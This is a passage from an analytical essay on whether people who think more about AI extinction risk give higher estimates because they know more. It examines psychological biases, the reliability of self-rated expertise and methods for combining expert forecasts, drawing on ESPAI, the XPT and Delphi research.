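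A modest rise could still matter for ESPAI, where the thought groups differed by 0.63. A change of +0.5 would take an estimate of 5% to about 8%, close to the high-thought group's median of 9%. If AI researchers who had barely thought about AI risk reacted as the Harvard newcomers did, and the change lasted, thinking could account for most of the gap. Both conditions are doubtful. The newcomers had chosen to attend the talk, and they already put the risk near 50%. ESPAI respondents who report a lot of thought have had years to read replies to the arguments as well as the arguments themselves.

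### When a change of mind is learning

An estimate can rise because someone has learned something, or because of how they went about thinking. One test comes from probability theory. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each of them:

current estimate = q × (estimate if persuaded) + (1 − q) × (estimate if not persuaded)

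Here q is the probability that she will be persuaded. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this rule to the sceptics. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that it will later rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

A person who expects a book to make her more worried should either raise her estimate before reading it or suspect that the book is one-sided. At Harvard, nine of the 15 people with little familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. This doesn't make them irrational, since they didn't know what they would hear, and a good argument would move most newcomers the same way. But a skilled speaker with a bad argument could do that too. The paper treats the audience's greater confidence afterwards as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a persuasive talk can make people more confident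 whether or not it is right.

Psychologists have also found that people's estimates and attitudes can change without new information. In the 1970s, Abraham Tesser showed that just thinking about something can make people's attitudes to it more extreme. In an experiment he ran with Orville Sadler, students encountered either a likeable or an unpleasant partner. Some then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted students did. Tesser thought this happened because people recall details that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't. The effect is weaker when people can check their thoughts against the thing itself, which nobody can do with an AI catastrophe.

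Tesser's effect would make worried people more worried and unworried people less worried. That would spread estimates out, but it wouldn't by itself raise the median estimate of people who think a lot about AI risk. The effect also didn't show up in the studies above. The two groups in *Roots of Disagreement* moved slightly closer together, and at Harvard people's starting estimates did not predict who would change. But those participants were listening to other people, and someone who thinks about AI risk alone for years may be more prone to the effect.

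Imagining an outcome has a more direct effect on how likely people think it is. A 1991 review by the psychologist Derek Koehler collected many experiments in which people judged an event more likely after explaining or imagining it. In one, John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. Koehler argued that people who imagine an event temporarily treat it as true, interpret the evidence in that light, and find it hard to stop doing so.

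Part of a safety researcher's job is working out how AI might destroy humanity, so this effect could raise their estimates over time. It can also lower estimates. Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to imagine vague ones such as an inflamed liver thought it less likely. So someone who tries and fails to picture how AI could kill everyone may come away reassured. One objection in *Roots of Disagreement* was that nobody had a concrete story of how everyone would die.

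### Splitting an outcome into cases

Detail can raise an estimate in another way. Amos Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event brings more evidence to mind. Their support theory gives the judged probability of A as opposed to B as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Splitting A into detailed cases usually increases s(A), even though A itself hasn't changed.

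Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Estimates for unnatural causes rose in the same way, from 32% to a total of 53%.

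Working through detailed scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later co-wrote the XPT and *Roots of Disagreement* reports, describes asking specialists to do this for the futures of countries such as Canada. They gave more probability to the outcomes they had broken down, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Open-minded specialists who drew on many different ideas were otherwise the best forecasters, but they were the most affected.

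Something similar may have happened in *Roots of Disagreement*. Participants also gave probabilities for several separate bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including deliberate extinction, accidental extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median total was 30%, not far from the concerned group's 40%. For a catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics' figure was only 0.12%. The longer period and the milder outcomes probably explain most of the gap between 0.12% and 30%, but support theory predicts that listing the outcomes separately would also raise the total by itself.

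People who worry about AI can reply that splitting an event into cases corrects a real mistake, because people neglect possibilities that nobody mentions. The students' estimates for causes of death partly support this. Splitting up natural causes brought their estimate closer to the true figure of about 92% of deaths. But unnatural causes accounted for only about 8%, and splitting those up raised an estimate that was already four times too high. Splitting therefore makes estimates more accurate only if they were too low to begin with, and nobody knows whether that is true of estimates of AI risk.

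Reading about how AI could turn out safe can offset the effect of reading about how it could go wrong. Suppose someone's evidence for catastrophe has a strength of 5 and her evidence for safety a strength of 95, which gives a 5% probability of catastrophe. If reading about different ways AI could go wrong doubles the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, her estimate rises to 10/(10 + 95), or 9.5%. This increase is about the same as the difference between ESPAI's two thought groups. If she then reads equally detailed accounts of how engineers might catch faults, governments might intervene and AI systems might turn out to have no dangerous aims, the strength of the evidence for safety also doubles. Her estimate returns to 10/(10 + 190), or 5%.

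Breaking an outcome into steps that must all happen lowers its estimated probability, whereas listing alternative routes to it has the opposite effect. Five necessary steps with a 60% chance each give an overall probability of only about 8%, and adding a sixth lowers it further. Sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong, while concerned participants argued that survival needs many things to go right. One concerned participant, asked for the best arguments on each side, wrote both "Extinction looks conjunctive" and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

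If people respond to whichever side they have just seen in detail, we would expect the reversal that the reader of AI Impacts' survey noticed. To test more fairly whether thinking teaches people something about AI risk, researchers could have them write out the routes to catastrophe and the routes to safety with equal care, in random order, and then give their estimates. If those estimates still rose compared with a control group's, extra detail about catastrophe could not explain the rise.

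## Are people who rate themselves as experts more accurate?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human extinction, but on other questions researchers have often asked people to rate their own expertise and then checked their answers. The self-ratings predicted fairly well which questions a group could answer, but they were a poor guide to which of its members to believe.

### RAND's almanac questions

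The American research institute RAND ran some of the earliest experiments in the 1960s, while developing the Delphi method for collecting expert opinion. In a Delphi exercise, people answer a questionnaire privately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The organisers usually take the median of the last round as the group's answer. Dalkey (1967) explains in *Delphi* that anonymity keeps the most talkative member of a group from deciding the outcome.

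Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, computed a group answer that took account of how competent respondents felt. They gave 23 people 20 "almanac" questions, which ask for facts that the organisers can look up but respondents are unlikely to know. According to Dalkey, another 11 people reconsidered their answers without seeing anyone else's, and their second answers were as accurate as the main group's. He thought simply rethinking a question might explain much of the change between rounds.

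In later experiments, extra thought did not reliably make answers more accurate. In 1968, RAND tested 14 groups of University of California students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports that when one group answered 20 questions again without feedback, its median improved on nine and got worse on nine. A second group improved on four and got worse on seven. The average error was also lower when students had about 30 seconds to answer than when they had one or two minutes. These were quick guesses about facts such as John F. Kennedy's 1960 vote in Texas, so they are weak evidence about the effect of years of thought.

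RAND's findings on self-ratings differed between sets of experiments. In his 1967 summary, Dalkey found no significant correlation in general between people's self-ratings and their individual accuracy, but organisers could usually pick out a more confident subgroup that did slightly but consistently better than the whole group. In the 1968 experiments, students rated their confidence or competence from 1 to 5, and Dalkey could not confirm in any experiment that the subgroup with higher self-ratings was more accurate. The correlation between self-ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another.

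Small groups would produce a similarly erratic range even if the true correlation were the same in every group. If it were 0.36 and each group had 20 members, chance would spread most of the results between about −0.1 and 0.7. The students' self-ratings may therefore have contained some information about who was accurate.

A subgroup can also do worse than the whole group even if its members are better individually, because averaging fewer answers cancels out fewer mistakes. If people's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

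σ / √n

Halving a group of 20 makes the error of its average about 41% larger. To make up for that, the 10 people who remain would need individual errors about 29% smaller than the original group's. The increase is smaller when people share misconceptions, since averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes.

Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1969), in *The Delphi Method, III*, again examined using self-ratings to choose more accurate subgroups. Their line of research ended up more favourable to the idea. *Group Judgment Technology*, a later outline of Dalkey's research programme, lists this kind of selection among the methods that improved accuracy much more than anonymous feedback had, and describes the correlation between accuracy and self-rated competence on a given question as small but statistically significant.

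### Which questions, and which people

Self-ratings were much more useful when Dalkey averaged them across a group. When two groups rated themselves on the same 20 questions, their average ratings rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.81. The groups were also more accurate on questions where their average rating was higher.

A simple model explains why an average can be informative when the individual ratings are not. Suppose that person i's rating on question q is

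rating = gᵢ + e_q + kᵢq

Here gᵢ is how generously the person rates themselves in general, e_q is how easy the question is for everyone, and kᵢq is that person's special knowledge of the question. Averaging over the same people makes the generosity term identical for every question and shrinks the special knowledge term towards zero, so the averages differ mostly because some questions are easier than others. But when two people rate themselves on the same question, their ratings can differ in both knowledge and generosity, and we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference comes from each.

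High average ratings were not enough by themselves, however. RAND measured a group's error as

E = |ln(group median / true answer)|

so an exact answer scores 0 and an answer that is wrong by a factor of two scores 0.69. On questions where the average rating was at least 3 and people's answers were close together, the error averaged 0.14, or roughly 15%. Where ratings were equally high but the answers were widely scattered, it averaged 1.58, or almost a factor of five. Dalkey thought that last figure might be an accident of having few such questions. But it makes sense that confident people who disagree with each other can't all know the answer, and the AI experts in the XPT disagreed enormously about extinction.

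### From almanacs to forecasts

People may half remember the answer to an almanac question, which they can't do with a forecasting question. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) checked whether the earlier results would carry over to forecasts. In May 1969, they had 151 students, in eight groups, predict things that would happen within about six months, such as how long the first American astronaut to leave the landing module would spend on the surface of the moon and how many games the Detroit Tigers would lose. The researchers later found satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40 questions.

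Average self-ratings worked at least as well for these forecasts as for almanac questions:

| Correlation across questions | Almanac questions | Short-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average self-rating and its error | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Spread of the group's answers and its error | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Dalkey and Brown say the correlations were significantly higher for forecasts, but with only 32 questions, the difference between −0.46 and −0.60 could easily be chance. The groups' average errors were similar on both kinds of question. Like Dalkey's earlier averages, these correlations show which questions a group will get right, but they don't show that the students who rated themselves highest did better than the others.

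Students are also not experts. Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* describes a 1973 test of 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany. They worked in groups of four to eleven and answered questions on banking, foreign trade and share prices. Some questions were about facts from roughly six months earlier, while others required forecasts, mostly no more than six months ahead. Before each answer, the bankers rated their expertise on that question from 1 to 5.

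In the RAND work, students could compare all the questions before rating themselves on any of them. Brockhoff saw this as a weakness and showed his bankers one question at a time, as many real exercises do. He expected groups with higher self-ratings to do better, but Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list his experiment among those that found no relationship between self-ratings and objective expertise.

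They list three more studies with the same result, and two in which self-ratings seemed to have some validity. One was their own 1996 experiment, in which people forecast economic and political events over several rounds and rated their confidence and expertise. Between rounds, some saw the other participants' average forecasts, some saw the others' reasons, and some saw nothing. Accuracy rose in all three groups, and most among the people who saw reasons. Those people changed their forecasts less readily than the rest, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other groups made bigger changes that were not usually improvements.

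Someone who often revises an estimate is not necessarily learning more than someone who holds firm. This limits what we can conclude from the *Roots of Disagreement* project, where neither the sceptics nor the concerned participants changed their estimates much. They may have been stubborn, or they may have responded correctly to unconvincing reasons.

Rowe and Wright describe a study in which Larreché and Moinpour compared self-ratings of expertise with an external measure. The group estimate became more accurate when the researchers kept only the answers of people whom the external measure identified as experts, but not when they selected people by their own confidence. This favours familiarity tests over general self-ratings, provided that the test measures the right kind of knowledge. Rowe and Wright recommend weighting all experts equally, because organisers rarely have a good enough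 record to tell who deserves more weight.

### Status and optimism

Colleagues might judge people's expertise better than the people themselves do. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand where 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity answered questions. Beforehand, they rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else present to do, on a scale from 0 to 10.

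Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely, with an overall correlation of 0.85. In some workshops, most participants were strangers who had heard about each person's career for only about a minute. They evidently judged one another by the same visible signs, such as years of experience, that they used to judge themselves. Most people rated themselves slightly lower than others rated them, so the experts were not simply boasting.

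Their shared expectations were a poor guide to who would do well. In the table, a negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors:

| Workshop | People | Questions | Correlation before discussion | Correlation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
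| 6 | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. That is fair as practical advice, but each workshop was too small to detect a modest link. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. The average across the workshops, weighted toward the larger ones, is about −0.18 both before and after discussion. Highly regarded experts may therefore have been slightly more accurate, although the average still falls just short of significance. The tests also had only five questions, which measure a person's accuracy very roughly and would weaken the correlation even if status and knowledge were related.

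Taken at face value, a correlation of −0.18 means that status accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's answer, or more accurate. Burgman and colleagues compared accuracy with ratings by peers, not self-ratings, but the two sets of ratings were so similar that self-ratings are unlikely to have predicted accuracy much better.

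Another drawback of colleagues' ratings is that people tend to nominate experts who agree with them, according to *Group Judgment Technology*. Where opinions are divided, as they are on AI risk, worried researchers and sceptics may each sincerely regard researchers who share their view as the best informed.

In *The Over-Optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2004), the economist Gunther Tichy analysed a large Austrian survey about future technologies. The more highly respondents rated their own knowledge of a technology, the more optimistic they tended to be about its prospects, and people in business were more optimistic than academics. Tichy argued that people deeply involved in a technology underestimate how hard it is to make it work and get people to adopt it. Another possible explanation is that the specialists knew about real advances that others had missed.

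Such optimism could push an estimate of AI risk up or down. A specialist who expects the technology to succeed quickly has a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but she may be just as optimistic that engineers will solve the safety problems.

Political forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists over almost two decades. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-informed specialists from other fields, though both groups did better than undergraduates. The experts whom the media consulted were often less accurate than less prominent ones. Forecasters who explained events with one big theory did especially badly on long-term forecasts about the region they knew best. Their knowledge seems to have helped them find support for their theory.

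*Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), by economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, tested researchers on something closer to their daily work. It asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 different incentives. The academics as a group came closer to the results than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. Citations, academic rank and field did not correlate with accuracy. Among the non-experts, effort and confidence did predict accuracy to some extent. The average of the academics' forecasts beat 96% of the individual academics.

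### Forecasting tournaments

Most tournaments grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Each p is a forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a government will fall this year scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, on that question if the government falls, and 0.64 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the long run, forecasters get their best score by giving the probability they believe.

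Mellers and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), studied 743 people who had forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project, a tournament team that Tetlock helped lead. Scores on a test of political knowledge correlated at about −0.2 with Brier scores, so people who knew more did slightly better. How often people updated their forecasts was a much stronger predictor, at about −0.5. But updating often is partly a matter of following the news until an answer becomes obvious, and the news won't gradually reveal whether AI will cause extinction in 2090.

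Satopää and colleagues used self-ratings differently in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (2014). More than 2,300 forecasters rated their expertise from 1 to 5 on individual questions about 166 international events. The researchers used these ratings to model how much to adjust each person's probabilities before combining them. They could estimate the adjustment for each rating because the events had known outcomes, which questions about extinction don't have.

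Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found in *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy* (2021) that intelligence tests and other traits help to identify good forecasters at the start of a tournament, but that past accuracy soon becomes the stronger predictor as results come in. *Group Judgment Technology* had already reported low but significant correlations between accuracy and standard tests of achievement and intelligence.

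*Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* reports that people judge their own competence more accurately after discussion, which makes their self-ratings more useful for combining their answers. For example, someone who thinks she knows a lot about chip exports may rate herself lower after talking to a person who negotiates them.

Discussion doesn't always make answers more accurate. In RAND's experiments, more often than not, groups that talked face to face ended up less accurate than the median of their members' private estimates. In workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, average accuracy improved after discussion every time. Participants wrote their final answers privately instead of agreeing on one, which may have protected them from pressure to conform. ESPAI respondents fill in the questionnaire alone, so they rate how much they have thought about the topic without a group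 discussion first.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Older predictions about AI give little support for trusting experts over other people. Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* describes an analysis of published predictions, which suggested that experts and non-experts differed little in accuracy. It contrasts these predictions with a 1973 poll by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, who asked 63 people working in or near the field when machines would match adult human intelligence. Seventeen said within 20 years, which was clearly wrong. Another 20 said about 50 years, and 26 said longer. Whether the 50-year answers were too early depends on how one judges today's systems. Michie's respondents were generally more cautious than the experts who chose to publish predictions.

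The XPT provides a more recent test, because participants in 2022 also made forecasts for the next few years. They predicted the best score that an AI system would achieve by June 2025 on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. These covered competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). They also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compares the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened:

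| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The experts also gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction.

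Participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk, so it does not suggest that more worried people understand AI better. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the whole set of short-run questions, but that set also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. Participants expected too little progress in AI but too much in some climate technologies, so an expert who did well on AI benchmarks could have lost that advantage on other subjects.

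The four AI results are also not fully independent, because language models improved quickly after 2022, which raised scores on all four tests. Anyone who expected fast progress, for whatever reason, would have forecast all four results more accurately than a cautious forecaster. The results are therefore better evidence of good judgement about the pace of AI progress than of general forecasting skill.

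The institute began a larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to collect forecasts repeatedly. Its early results showed few systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Many of these forecasts concern 2030 or 2040, so it will take years to find out whether the experts are right again.

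### Why benchmarks reveal little about extinction

Someone who predicted AI's test scores correctly has shown that they understand how quickly its abilities improve. But an estimate of extinction risk also depends on questions that test scores don't settle, such as whether engineers manage to control very capable systems, whether governments intervene, and whether an attempted takeover succeeds.

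The XPT gives a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters. When superforecasters assumed that very capable AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk moved a little under halfway to the AI experts' median, measured in log-odds. Even if superforecasters were completely wrong about the speed of progress, correcting only that mistake would presumably leave most of them less worried than the typical AI expert.

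Scoring the extinction forecasts themselves would not settle the argument either. Suppose there were many independent worlds, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and one forecaster always said 5% while another always said 9%. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score would be worse by (0.09 − 0.05)², or 0.0016. But the gap between their scores on a single world would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.017, because catastrophes are rare and each one favours the higher forecast. We have only one world, and it would take about 475 for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

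People can score forecasts of human extinction only if they survive. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecast of 5% will have a better Brier score than one of 9%, and a forecast of 0% will have the best score. That would be true even if the actual risk had been 9%.

### When self-ratings help

Self-rated expertise deserves more trust in fields where people quickly find out whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters improve with experience because they can check their predictions within a few days. A forecaster who has often been wrong about thunderstorms has good reason to give herself a low rating on them. Someone who has thought about extinction from AI for ten years has never been able to check an estimate against the outcome. He has had more chance to learn about the speed of AI progress, since he can compare his expectations with new systems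 as they come out.

Ratings are also more informative when each person rates their knowledge of several questions. ESPAI could ask respondents to rate their knowledge of how soon AI will master particular tasks, when HLMI will arrive and whether it would cause extinction. If a researcher gave herself 4 for the tasks and 1 for extinction, her general modesty or self-confidence couldn't explain the difference. If nearly everyone showed the same pattern, the RAND results suggest that the group's extinction estimate would deserve less trust than its estimates for the tasks. ESPAI already asks how much thought respondents have given to two subjects, but researchers have mostly used the answers to compare one person with another.

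Self-ratings are harder to trust when respondents have a stake in the answer. Brockhoff doubted that laboratory findings on self-ratings would apply to real situations with conflicting interests. A banker gains little by overstating her knowledge of last winter's interest rates, especially if she can win a book for accuracy. On AI risk, by contrast, people may rate themselves highly to give authority to a view they already hold, and both a safety campaigner and a company executive have reason to do this. Anonymity means respondents can't impress an audience, but those who know that organisers will give experts more weight still have a reason to call themselves experts.

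## How should forecasts be combined when attention and worry go together?

Anyone who combines forecasts must assume, at least implicitly, some reason why they differ. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) distinguishes two approaches. In the empirical approach, analysts use past outcomes to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight. In the model-based approach, they have no outcomes, so they propose a plausible explanation of how and why forecasts miss the truth. A single questionnaire such as ESPAI yields only forecasts, so the empirical approach is unavailable. The model-based approach requires an answer to the disputed question of whether people who have thought more about AI risk know more or were more worried to begin with.

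### Equal weights

Equal weights work well when people's mistakes are partly independent and cancel out, or when nobody can tell who is more accurate. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, calls the simple average of people's best guesses surprisingly robust and says it often beats weighted combinations. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review of expert judgement research, also finds equal weights robust.

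Analysts who weight everyone equally still have to choose how to combine the answers. For ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. In log-odds, those figures are 1.3 apart, about twice the gap between the medians of the two thought groups. Choosing between the mean and the median matters more here than choosing between the groups. Averaging log-odds is a third option, but an answer of 0% has no log-odds, so analysts must first replace it with a small positive number.

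Weighting all respondents equally also gives more influence to the levels of attention with more respondents. ESPAI's high-thought group was almost twice the size of its low-thought group, so a change in who replies could change the overall result even if nobody changed their mind.

### Filters and self-ratings

Filtering on reported thought assumes that people above the cutoff are more accurate as a group, by enough to justify excluding everyone else. Weighting answers by their step on the thought scale keeps everyone, but assumes that an opinion's value rises in proportion to the step number. Weighting by self-rated expertise assumes that people can judge their own expertise and use the scale in the same way, and the evidence for that is weak.

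All three rules are also easy to manipulate, since ticking a higher box costs nothing.

### Cooke's calibration questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model", which weights experts by how well they answer a set of calibration questions from their own field. The experts answer these along with the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them in time, but the experts don't know them.

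Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, explain how the scoring works. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often the truth actually fell in each interval and computes

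D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

Here N is the number of calibration questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares. D is zero if the shares match perfectly. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would get a D at least this large by chance. Three invented experts with 20 questions each show how quickly it falls:

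| Expert | True values in the four intervals | D | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

An expert could score well by giving enormously wide ranges, so Cooke also measures *informativeness*, or how concentrated an expert's ranges are compared with a broad background distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to

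statistical accuracy × informativeness

and is zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score. Statistical accuracy varies so much more than informativeness that it largely determines the weights.

In the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. One version of the method also replaces the self-rating with the width of the expert's range, which is harder to fake. Experts who know little about a question can give a wider range, which lowers their weight on that question. If they narrow their ranges to gain influence, they risk missing the true values and losing statistical accuracy.

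Cooke and Goossens compared the results for 45 panels on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and banking. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. Equal weights came first in only one panel. The test favored performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to score the results. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods do better on data used to set them up than on fresh data. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* cites a later review in which performance weights beat equal weights in 74% of 73 studies.

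Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that his method also does better on questions that were not used to set the weights. Across 49 studies, the median of the performance-weighted distribution was off by an average of 220% of the true value, compared with 380% for the equally weighted distribution. Averaging the experts' medians gave an error of about 147,000%. A few enormous misses dominate these averages, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that how analysts combine forecasts can matter more than which experts they give more weight.

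### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed weighting people by how much they improve the group's forecast. For an event that either happens or doesn't, their score for the group is

S = 100 − 100 × (outcome − average forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst removes one person, recalculates the average and the score, and subtracts the new score from the old one. That person's contribution is the average of this difference over all the events they forecast. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and it happens. The group's average is 50% and its score is 75.

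| Person removed | Average of the other two | Score without them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 57.75 | +17.25 |
| 60% | 45% | 69.75 | +5.25 |
| 10% | 70% | 91 | −16 |

The analyst then drops everyone whose average contribution is negative and weights the others in proportion to their average contributions. People raise their contribution most by being right when the rest of the group is wrong. Ordinary accuracy is a weaker measure of relative skill because nearly everyone scores well on easy questions.

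Budescu and Chen tested this on 420 volunteers who had each answered at least 10 forecasting questions about current events on a website. They calculated the weights for each event from the other events. The mean score was 88.3 with contribution weights and 83.7 with equal weights. Weighting all 420 people by their past accuracy gave only 77.4. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later events, although they did worse on average for economic events.

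The volunteers had also rated their own knowledge and reported their education, forecasting experience and time spent reading news, but all of these correlated only weakly with their contributions. Time spent reading news is probably the closest to ESPAI's measure of thought, so its weak correlation is some evidence against using reported attention as a substitute for a track record.

### A risk that resolves once or never

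Both performance-based methods need many questions with known answers. Budescu and Chen required at least 10 per person because a shorter record can mostly reflect luck. Human extinction can't provide such a record, because it happens at most once and nobody could update the weights afterwards.

Analysts could instead weight people by how well they forecast benchmark scores, AI incidents or new regulations. This assumes that people who are good at those forecasts are also good at forecasting extinction, but skill may not carry over even between much closer subjects. Budescu and Chen also analysed professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank, which covered inflation and economic growth in the same economy, nine months ahead. Only 27% of the economists made a positive contribution to both sets of forecasts, while 41% did so for one but not the other.

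In the XPT, forecasters' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. If that holds elsewhere, weighting people by short-run accuracy would give roughly the same combined extinction estimate as weighting them equally.

Cooke and Goossens say that experts' performance on calibration questions must be relevant to the questions of interest. If analysts can't find suitable calibration questions, Cooke and Goossens say they should give up on "rational consensus", in which everyone agrees on a method before seeing its result. Alternatives include a census, which describes the spread of opinion among experts, and political consensus, which gives each interested group equal weight. ESPAI is essentially a census, so its medians describe what researchers think and are not a tested estimate of the risk.

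### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in 2017 that doesn't need respondents' track records. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method picks it even if most respondents said yes.

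To apply this method to AI risk, organisers could ask respondents whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%, and what share of respondents will say that it is. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 47% gave at least 10% on the general wording. The surprisingly popular answer would have been "at least 10%" if respondents had predicted 30% on average, and "below 10%" if they had predicted 60%. ESPAI didn't collect such predictions, but Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The method can't use those answers because they don't show the direction of the disagreement.

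The method assumes that people with the right answer understand the common mistake better than those who make it understand the right answer. That is plausible for questions about state capitals, but on AI risk, worried researchers and sceptics both think they can explain the other side's mistake. People can also misjudge their colleagues' opinions for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, the man who organised the 2021 survey of safety researchers overestimated how worried they were.

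### An illustrative correction for selection

Another model-based approach is to estimate what less attentive respondents would say if they had thought as much as the others. The following is illustrative arithmetic, since nobody knows how much of the gap between ESPAI's thought groups comes from selection. The low-thought group's median was 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and the high-thought group's was 9%, or −2.31. If s is the share of the gap due to selection, the corrected estimate in log-odds is

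corrected estimate = −2.94 + (1 − s) × 0.63

| Share of the gap due to selection | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A quarter | 7.8% |
| Half | 6.7% |
| Three-quarters | 5.8% |
| All | 5% |

The range from 5% to 9% is small compared with the differences between expert groups. In the XPT, the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians differed by 2.1 in log-odds, more than three times the width of this range. Someone trying to choose between those groups would gain little from knowing the exact value of s.

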